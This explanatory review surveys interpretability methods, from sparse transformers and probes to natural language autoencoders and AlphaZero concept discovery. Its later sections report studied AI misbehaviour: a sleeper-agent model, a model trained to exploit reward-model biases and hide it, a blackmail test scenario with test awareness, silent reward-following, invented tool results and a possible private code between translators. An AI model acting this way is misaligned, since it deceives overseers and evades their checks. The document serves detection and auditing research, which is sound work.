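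An EBM may also be less readable than its design suggests. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the terms for pairs of columns often have shapes too irregular to interpret or compare with expert knowledge. Koike replaced each term with a single smooth bump. On six data sets, the new model was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pair terms. Some of the accuracy of models designed to be readable may therefore come from parts that people can't read.

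### When a trade-off is real

In *Shaking up the dogma*, the philosophers Grote and Buchholz argue that a trade-off is genuine only if it is impossible to have both things fully and the choice between them is hard, with each option better in some important way. They know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability conflict in general, and they doubt that one is likely while "interpretable" has no fixed meaning. The theorems on the price of explainability avoid this problem by defining "interpretable" in one way, as having the form of a threshold tree.

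COMPAS fails the first condition, because a short list of rules performs as well. Grote and Buchholz say that AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, fails the second. Biologists can treat its predictions as hypotheses and check them by experiment, so accuracy clearly matters more than understanding the network. But AlphaFold is still not readable, so only cases like COMPAS support the view that one representation can serve both people and machines.

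Grote and Buchholz also note that Rudin's method needs data with meaningful columns, while machine learning brings the largest benefits on data without them. They suggest building expert knowledge into neural networks instead. One such network for mammograms compares parts of a new image with typical examples from its training and shows the doctor which parts it used. It was nearly as accurate as the best networks. But it is still a deep network, and the doctor can follow only the final comparison.

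### Putting named concepts inside a network

A *concept bottleneck model* gives images the meaningful columns they lack. One part of the model turns an image into scores for a list of named concepts, and a second part predicts the answer from those scores alone. The second part is usually simple, often a weighted sum with few terms (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023, *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*), so a person can see how much each concept contributed.

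Here is an invented model that identifies a bird as a robin if its total is above 3. The photo shows a robin in poor light, and the model misses the red breast:

| Concept | Weight | Model's score | Contribution | Contribution after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red breast | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Brown back | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hooked beak | −3 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| **Total** | | | **1.4** | **4.6** |

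A birdwatcher who can see the red breast changes the first score to 1. The model then adds up the contributions again and gives the right answer without retraining. It computes that answer from the same numbers the birdwatcher uses to see what went wrong.

This works only if each score measures just the concept it is named after. When a score also carries information about something else, the problem is called *leakage*. Suppose the model gives red breasts a score of 0.9 in gardens and 0.7 in woods. Both scores correctly indicate a red breast, so a check of the concept's accuracy finds no problem. But the second part of the model can use the difference as evidence of the habitat, and therefore of the species. If the birdwatcher then sets the score to 1, that evidence is lost and the prediction may get worse.

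Marconato and colleagues prove that leakage is a failure of *disentanglement*, which requires each score to depend on only one underlying property. This suggests testing for leakage by changing only the background in a picture of a bird and checking whether the score for "red breast" changes. The concepts must also suit the reader, since "intraepithelial" may be essential for a doctor but useless for a patient.

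Leakage makes the accuracy of these models hard to interpret. If two species match on every concept in the list, even perfect concept scores can't distinguish them, so a bottleneck without leakage has to lose some accuracy. A leaky one can recover it by encoding the missing information in the score for a different concept. A small accuracy gap is therefore encouraging only if the scores have also passed a test for leakage. Designers can add concepts, but then people have more to read and someone usually has to label more examples.

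### Language models with almost all their weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restricted the model's connections rather than specifying its concepts in advance, because nobody has a complete list of the concepts a language model needs. In a dense model, each neuron affects many others, but in their sparsest models only about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero. Spreading a concept over many neurons then uses up scarce connections, which discourages superposition.

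The models are small transformers (the usual type of language model) that continue Python code. After each training step, the program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts with a dense model and gradually keeps fewer weights, usually until halfway through training. It also keeps only about a quarter of the activations at each step of the computation.

To test whether the result was readable, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. In one, the model has to close a string with whichever quotation mark opened it, single or double. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, and continue with ".add" or "+=".

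For each task, they then looked for the smallest *circuit*, or part of the model, that can do the task alone. A circuit consists of nodes, which are single numbers in the computation, and edges, the non-zero weights between them. A pruning program removes as many nodes as possible by fixing each at its average value, while keeping the error on the task below a target. The usual target corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. At the same error, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance.

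### Following a circuit

A person can check every step of the circuit for closing strings, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an *attention head*, a part of the model that copies information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. This value makes the model predict the matching closing mark.

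A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It has a detector for opening brackets and an attention head that averages the detector's value over all the text so far. If the average is above a threshold, the model treats the list as nested and closes it with two brackets.

Suppose the detector is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the cut-off is 0.15. After 10 tokens, the average is 0.1 for a flat list with one opening bracket and 0.2 for a nested list with two, so the model classifies both correctly. But if the nested list reaches 40 tokens without another opening bracket, the average falls to 0.05, and the model should misclassify it as flat. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the complete model. They also predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close a flat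 list with two brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

These predictions are better evidence than the size of the circuits. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with English sentences and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the pruning program also found a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she".

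In other cases, a node had one meaning in the pruned circuit and a different one in the full model. Drori concluded that the pruning method is flawed, which leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. Drori also fixed the removed nodes at zero instead of at their averages, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger, because predictions based on it held in the unpruned model.

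### What the sparse models cost

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both in training and in use. Most of their multiplications involve a zero, but skipping these usually means not using the chip units designed for dense matrices. On Nvidia's H100, those units can do about 989 trillion operations a second, while all the others together can do about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues expect better software to reduce this inefficiency, but they argue that even special chips couldn't remove it, because fetching weights one at a time takes extra wiring.

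Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A year later, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still listed both the cost and the size limit as problems. Even in the small models, some nodes in the circuits for harder tasks had several meanings. The team thinks there may be no simple description of how more capable models do some complex tasks.

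Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same makes its circuits smaller and its predictions better. A larger sparse model can therefore be more readable and more capable than a smaller one. Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and study them for patterns that also occur in larger dense models. They don't expect to build a readable model that competes with the best models.

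They also tried to connect the two kinds of model with *bridges*, each a pair of functions that convert a dense model's activations into a sparse model's and back. They trained a sparse model with a bridge before each step of its computation, so that the two models could exchange activations partway through and still predict the text well. They then gave both models a string that began with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's value for quote type from double to single, and used a bridge to convert that change into one for the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a smaller effect.

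Both tests used models with only four layers. If bridges work for large models, people could study a sparse model of one important behaviour, such as deception, while the dense model remained in use. But this would require two representations, and people would have to trust the bridge between them.

### Reading single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether people could understand single weights without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions changed most, and had another language model write a short rule describing those places. One rule was "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

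They then switched the weight back on only where the rule applied. To pass, a rule had to restore at least 75% of the weight's effect, while switching the weight on everywhere else could restore at most 25%. The rule also had to work reliably on new text. In the sparse model from Gao and colleagues, 15% of the non-zero weights had a rule that passed. In Drori's pair of models of the same design, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. In Pythia-70m, another dense model, 0.4% passed.

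Sparse training clearly helped, but most of the non-zero weights still failed the test. Some of these weights may have a clear role that the rules couldn't express, since the rules could refer only to nearby tokens and not, for example, to whether a phrase describes a person. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

Ordinary models may also be less tangled than these results suggest. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that many of the neurons in a dense language model give as sparse a description of its computation as sparse autoencoders do, and they used those neurons to trace circuits directly. A person would then have fewer parts to examine without sparse training, but would still have to work out what each neuron means.

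## Second view: keep the machine's representation and translate it

Many interpretability researchers leave a model's representation unchanged and build a separate tool that translates parts of it into something people can read. The model loses no performance, because the tool reads its activations without changing them. The tool also works on existing models, whereas a concept bottleneck or weight-sparse model needs special training from the start. It uses extra computing power only when someone inspects the model, while a weight-sparse model needs extra computing power for everything it does.

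People then have to trust the translation, which may leave things out or get them wrong, as with the bridges between sparse and dense models. The tools range from classifiers that report one fact to language models that write several paragraphs. The more expressive tools can reveal things nobody thought to ask about, but they can be wrong in more ways.

### Probes

A probe answers one question that a researcher chose beforehand. To build one for sentiment, the researcher runs the model on texts labelled positive or negative, records the activations at one layer and trains a classifier on them. A linear probe computes

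ŷ = g(w·h + b),

where h is the activation, w is a direction, b is a number and g turns the result into a probability. Training sets w and b. With 4,096 activations, a reading takes only 4,096 multiplications, so a probe can check every token the model processes.

A probe's training examples don't have to resemble the behaviour it should detect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a *sleeper agent*, a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a prompt that gives the year as 2024. They averaged the model's activations for questions like "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other. Used as a probe, the resulting direction ranked triggered inputs above ordinary ones more than 99% of the time, although the training examples contained neither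 the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The researchers think this worked because the activations for triggered and ordinary inputs were so far apart that many directions would separate them. A subtler difference could be much harder to find.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. One way to find out is to remove the probe's direction from the activation, which gives

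h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w,

and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, the information probably mattered. If it doesn't, the model may simply have another copy. A flexible probe can also succeed by memorising its examples, so researchers train a second one on random labels for comparison. If the probe scores 90% on real labels and 85% on random ones, most of its success says little about the model.

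### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a question in advance. It learns a dictionary of n directions, d₁ to dₙ, usually many more than the activation has dimensions. It then describes an activation h as a weighted sum of a few of them:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + c

The weight fᵢ measures how strongly entry i is present, and ĥ is the reconstructed activation. Training adjusts the directions dᵢ and eᵢ and the constants bᵢ and c to minimise

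‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds λ for each unit of weight and so favours descriptions with few entries. Each dᵢ has length 1, because otherwise the program could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the weights smaller.

The earlier example of five features in two dimensions shows what the penalty does. Suppose the dictionary contains the five correct directions, arranged in a pentagon. Several descriptions can then reconstruct the same activation perfectly:

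| Features present | Possible description | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 1 × d₁ | 1.00 |
| 1 alone | 1.62 × d₂ + 1.62 × d₅ | 3.24 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 × d₁ + 1 × d₃ | 2.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 × d₂ | 0.62 |

The penalty favours the right description if only feature 1 is present, but if features 1 and 3 are both present, it favours the wrong one, which mentions only feature 2. Such coincidences are much less common when there are thousands of dimensions and the features are rare.

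The dictionary entries are lists of numbers without names. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that the labels are added later, by inspection. A person or another language model reads the texts in which an entry has its largest weights and writes a label such as "chocolate in recipes". EleutherAI, a research group that has automated this step, points out that if every entry had a good label, a language model could work out the weights from the labels alone, and people could eventually rewrite the whole model in readable terms. But sparse autoencoders don't reconstruct activations perfectly, so even perfect labels wouldn't fully describe the activations. The dictionary may also have no entry for a concept that was rare in its training texts.

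### Words the model is ready to produce

Dictionary entries don't need labels if each one already corresponds to a word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes a dictionary with one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary.

To find these directions, the researchers measured how a small change in an activation at one layer affects the final layer's activations, both at the same position in the text and at later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J for each layer. For an activation h, the *Jacobian lens* computes

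softmax(U · norm(Jh)),

where norm rescales the vector, U is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging over many prompts picks out words that the model could use if the occasion arose, including ones it never writes in the current text.

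For example, the researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 prompts that each required an unstated intermediate step, similar swaps gave the answer for the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

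Only a few of these directions are strongly active at once. The paper defines the *J-space* as the set of vectors that are weighted sums of a few of these directions, usually with at most 25 directions and no negative weights. The J-space part of an activation accounted for at most 10% of the variance at any layer, but it had a large effect on what the model reported. In one experiment, the researchers told the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping only the J-space part of the concept's representation for that of another concept put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for an equally large change to the rest of the representation.

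The J-space mattered much less for routine processing. When asked about a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage, the model answered García Márquez. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space changed the answer to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A translation into words might therefore capture much of a model's explicit reasoning but miss most of its other processing.

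The lens also works poorly on concepts that take more than one token, and a list of words doesn't show how the words relate to each other. For example, if "reward" and "bias" both appear, a person still has to guess whether the model is exploiting a bias or trying to avoid one.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle can express such relations, because it is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines an oracle that is a copy of the model under study with some extra training. Its prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens, and the activations take the placeholders' positions.

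To train an oracle, researchers need activations about which they can already answer some questions. In one method, they instruct the model to sound triumphant in its next reply and record its activation at the end of that instruction. They then give the oracle the activation, but not the instruction, and train it to answer a question about how the model will respond. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used a broader mix of tasks and found that oracles could answer questions quite unlike those they were trained on.

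An oracle can miss a concept that is present in the activation, or give an answer that the activation does little to support. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) discusses tests on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. One remedy is to ask the same question several times and keep only answers that agree, though an oracle can be consistently wrong.

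The question itself can also suggest an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of the question shifted scores by up to 10%. When asked why a model had given a particular answer to a question about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a fabricated explanation about making a brand name memorable. If a researcher asks whether a model thinks its user is Russian, a "yes" may come from the wording of the question rather than from the activation.

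### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed *natural language autoencoders* (NLAs) to describe activations in ordinary language without asking a question. An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives one activation in place of a token in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* estimates the original activation from that description alone. It contains only the layers up to the one the activation came from, plus a final step that converts its own activation into the estimate.

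If V is the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and z a description that V writes for the activation h, training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖².

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, which they get by dividing this error by the error from always guessing the average activation and subtracting the result from 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.8 and the NLA's error is 0.2, the fraction is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75.

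An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation from a middle layer in place of a token. The team therefore first gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it what a language model would need to be "thinking about" to predict the next words. Claude never saw the activations, so its answers were essentially summaries of the text. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After this warm start, the reconstructions usually explained 0.3–0.4 of the variance in the activations.

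Further training then used the model's activations without any summaries. Because words can't be adjusted in small steps, this stage trained the verbalizer with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they receive higher rewards. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and those that lead to better reconstructions become more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from these descriptions. The final NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

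A description can hold much less information than the vector it describes. Five hundred tokens can carry at most about 8,500 bits, roughly an eighth of the capacity of a vector of 4,096 activations, so the verbalizer can include only part of the vector's information.

### Editing the description

If a description captures something the model uses, changing it should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit.

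The researchers edited this description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. They then took the difference between the two as a direction and added it to Claude's activation at the line break. Claude then wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time and sometimes produced odd phrases, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, so the description was not yet good enough to replace the activation.

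Adding a direction derived from the word "mouse" might simply make Claude more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had planned. Another experiment reduced this problem by asking Claude for an odd number when the system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude usually gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and added the corresponding direction, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. Since the edit contained no instruction to choose odd numbers, this is better evidence that the descriptions captured something Claude used to choose. However, Claude's original behaviour depended on small details of the setup, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

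### Signs that a model recognises a test

Anthropic tests how its models behave in invented situations before releasing them. In one, Claude learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could use the affair to blackmail him. A model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in real use. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but NLA descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

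Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, reports that NLA descriptions showed signs of test awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding. The figure was under 1% in ordinary use of Claude.

Nobody can check directly what Claude believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect its beliefs. When they rewrote test questions to look like ordinary requests, signs that Claude was aware of being tested became less common or stayed equally common. The signs became more common when they pushed Claude's activations towards a direction associated with being tested, and less common when they pushed them away from it.

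These results support using NLAs to compare tests, but not to estimate how often a model recognises that it is being tested. The researchers read activations at 50 positions in each run and counted the run as aware if any one description mentioned a test. If just 0.1% of descriptions did so by mistake, about 5% of runs would count as aware from those mistakes alone. The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it found fewer aware runs than could be identified from Claude's written reasoning, apparently because the 50 positions often fell outside the relevant passage.

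### Finding a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared NLAs with sparse autoencoders in an auditing game. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that an Anthropic team had trained to exploit errors in a *reward model*, a program that scores answers during training. The team first trained Claude on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The team then trained Claude to act on 47 of these biases and hide what it was doing.

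An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated this model. To win, the agent had to discover that the odd behaviours had a common cause, which was that the model knew about the biases and was exploiting them. Without access to the training data, the agent won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had a sparse autoencoder. The sparse autoencoder had entries for particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. The NLA isn't limited to a fixed dictionary, so it could write phrases like "known reward model biases".

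This comparison is fair for the case where neither tool has trained on the documents that produced the hidden motive. In earlier work, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder that had trained on those documents. The NLA also had an advantage, because it began as a copy of the model under investigation and so its weights already contained some knowledge of the documents. When agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, which included the invented study, they did well without an NLA, and adding one did not improve their results. When they could search all the training data, they looked mainly at the later stages and did worse, and an NLA helped.

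A later paper, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), tested whether NLAs can reveal knowledge that a model fails to report. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. Under almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, it was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Qwen had therefore represented information from the text that it couldn't easily report. Claude Opus 4.8, however, was much more accurate from the text alone. So for questions about a text, giving the text to a stronger model may be more useful than translating a weak model's activations.

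### The cost of reading everything

An NLA leaves the original model unchanged, but training and running one takes a lot of compute. Training one for Gemma-3-27B, a medium-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, not counting the warm start. Describing every activation in a 10,000-token conversation would require about 5 million tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard a conversation of that length as roughly the practical limit, so people must choose which parts of a longer one to examine. Probes and sparse autoencoders need so much less compute that they can be run much more widely.

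Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions by averaging the activations from up to 256 neighbouring positions. This made it easier to detect information spread over a whole passage. For example, Qwen sometimes invented a result when a tool was broken, and descriptions of averaged activations were more likely to reveal this, as long as the average didn't extend beyond the invented passage. But averaging made it harder to find a secret word that showed up mainly at one position.

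### False claims

NLAs often make false claims about the input. In the rabbit example, the NLA quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts, 64% of its claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% of its claims about named things and 24% about details. For a text on Korean historical records, it correctly identified the subject but named a source that the text didn't mention. Independent tests of NLAs for open models gave worse results. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that the input text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of claims.

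Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes and for claims that recur at several positions, since both are more likely to be true. This approach helped with an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA repeatedly described the user as a Russian speaker, even before the prompt contained any plausible clue. These descriptions led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, though they didn't prove the cause. The researchers later found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

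Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check than quotations, which people can compare with the text. The figures for factual claims don't show how often claims about reasoning are wrong.

### Why the writing gets worse

The writing also became less clear as training went on, even though the descriptions became more informative. This follows from the training objective, because the text z affects the error ‖h − R(z)‖² only through the reconstruction R(z). The formula has no term that rewards clear sentences, true statements, or even text that a person can understand. A private code between the verbalizer and reconstructor could earn the same reward as good English.

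The warm start and a penalty for departing too far from it keep the text readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs produced garbled text while their reconstructions improved. The conflict between readable and efficient representations can therefore arise again inside the translator, because the text has to be useful to a machine.

To check for a private code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French and changed the order of their points. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. But a description can identify an activation and still be poor. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar method that Slava Chalnev developed independently. The method's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000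 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Picking one item out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits, which a few distinctive details can supply.

Rewarding accuracy directly helps, but it has side effects. Bazzani and Mossing added a language model that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they used it throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which made them safer but less useful. Using it only for the last 50 steps made the claims more accurate and did little harm, although the NLA became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had added to the activations.

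More training on reconstruction alone doesn't solve the problem either. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every test score improved over the first 100 steps. After that, the NLAs became worse at revealing how Qwen solved a maths problem or when a book was written, even though their reconstructions kept improving. Those facts may have contributed little to reconstruction, so the verbalizer replaced them with details that helped the reconstructor more and people less.

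## Third view: teach people the machine's concepts

A translation can use only words that people already have. If a model groups cases in a way that nobody has named, a natural language autoencoder has to describe the group in the nearest familiar terms, and the description may leave out what is new about it. Some researchers therefore want people to learn the machine's concepts.

People have changed their representations before. Someone who grew up writing XLVIII and then learned to write 48 could do sums that had been too hard. *Cognitive Artifacts* counts Arabic numerals and the abacus among the tools people can internalise, so that they think better even without the tool.

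### Sliders for a model's dimensions

In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, Carter and Nielsen (2017) proposed building such tools from neural networks. They wanted computers to change the representations people think with, rather than just provide answers.

One of their examples is a font design tool. A network learns from many fonts to describe each one by a short list of numbers and to draw its letters from that list. As with the sleeper-agent probe, subtracting one average from another gives a direction. Here, subtracting the average list for other fonts from the average list for bold fonts gives a direction for "bold". Adding this direction to any font's list makes that font bolder, and a designer controls how much with a slider.

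Designers already know what "bold" means, but a slider works just as well for a direction that has no name. A user could learn what the direction does by moving the slider and watching the letters change. Carter and Nielsen demonstrated such interfaces but didn't test whether users learn anything they can apply elsewhere.

### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

The best-known test of whether people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts can be read from its activations, although its training included no human games. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people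 don't have.

The researchers first needed positions that called for advanced knowledge. They had AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself and kept the 3,974 positions where its final version and a slightly weaker one from earlier in training preferred different moves.

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who will win, with a search that tries out continuations. For each position, the search provides a line of play that AlphaZero chose and others that it considered and rated clearly worse. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the choice, and that a direction v in the network's activations represents it. If zₜ⁺ is the activation after t moves of the chosen line and zₜ⁻ the activation after t moves of a worse one, they looked for the v that minimises

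|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every t.

The concept must therefore be at least as strong in the chosen line at every step. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality. Finding v is a *convex optimisation* problem, so a solver can't get stuck on an answer that is only better than its neighbours. In practice the solver also needs a minimum gap between the two sides, because a v of all zeros would otherwise meet every condition.

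Suppose the required gap is 1, and the activations in the chosen line exceed those in the worse line by (2, 1, 0) after one move and by (2, −1, 1) after two. The solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which uses only the first entry, where the chosen line is higher by 2 both times. Minimising the sum of absolute values tends to give sparse vectors like this one, which are less likely to mix several concepts.

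The method worked reasonably well on concepts that already have names. Vectors for the presence of a particular piece met the conditions on 99% of new examples, vectors for strategic themes such as open files did so on 92%, and vectors for the concepts that the chess engine Stockfish uses to evaluate positions did so on 76%.

### Keeping what is teachable and new

Most of the vectors were useless for teaching because they stood for familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To filter them, Schut and colleagues collected *prototypes* of each concept, positions where its vector v favours AlphaZero's chosen line over a worse one. They then looked for a student that could play chess but didn't know the concept. They chose the latest version of AlphaZero from earlier in training that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.

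They trained the student to imitate the final version of AlphaZero on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A concept counted as teachable if training on the prototypes helped more than training on the random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

Schut and colleagues next filtered the concepts for novelty. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network, and found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed its vector better than the grandmasters' did, no matter how many directions were used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original ones.

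The novelty score is only indirect evidence that a concept is new to people. It compares games as AlphaZero's network represents them, and grandmasters may know an idea they rarely have reason to play.

### Four grandmasters

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names the four players who took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Their puzzles were prototypes that had passed further checks. AlphaZero's estimate of the result had to match the result when it played the position out, and its evaluation had to stay stable along the lines it recommended. The researchers also removed positions with known solutions.

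Each player worked on three or four concepts, with no overlap between players, and nobody told them what the concepts were. The test had three phases:

1. For two hours, the player solved about four puzzles per concept.
2. For one hour, the player studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations and some alternatives.
3. For two hours, the player solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

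An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move and the player's notes didn't give a wrong reason for it. The results don't say which player was which:

| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **All** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** |

In one puzzle from the first phase, the player moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which tempts Black to chase it away with a pawn. Only after the pawn advanced did AlphaZero retreat the bishop to the square the player had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the cover around Black's king, which several moves later lets White give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice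 loses. The player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

Grandmasters already know about provoking pawn moves and sacrificing queens, but they were surprised by the combination and by where AlphaZero used it. Schut and colleagues tried to describe this concept in words but warn that their description may miss much of it. The puzzles avoided that problem by teaching through examples.

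Teaching didn't always work. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. One concept involved using extra space on the board instead of winning back a lost pawn. The player who was taught it found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, but rejected AlphaZero's move in a similar puzzle afterwards.

### What the chess scores can show

The study had no control group of players. The experiment with student networks included a comparison with random positions, but every grandmaster saw AlphaZero's solutions for the concepts in the final test. The gain could therefore come partly from practice with this kind of puzzle. The last phase may also have had easier puzzles, since the researchers divided them at random and there were only a few per concept. Or the players may have learned a general lesson, such as "look for the move that seems wrong". Schut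 and colleagues acknowledge this last possibility but think that players at this level search for such moves anyway. A second group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same final test, to show whether the gain came from learning the specific concepts.

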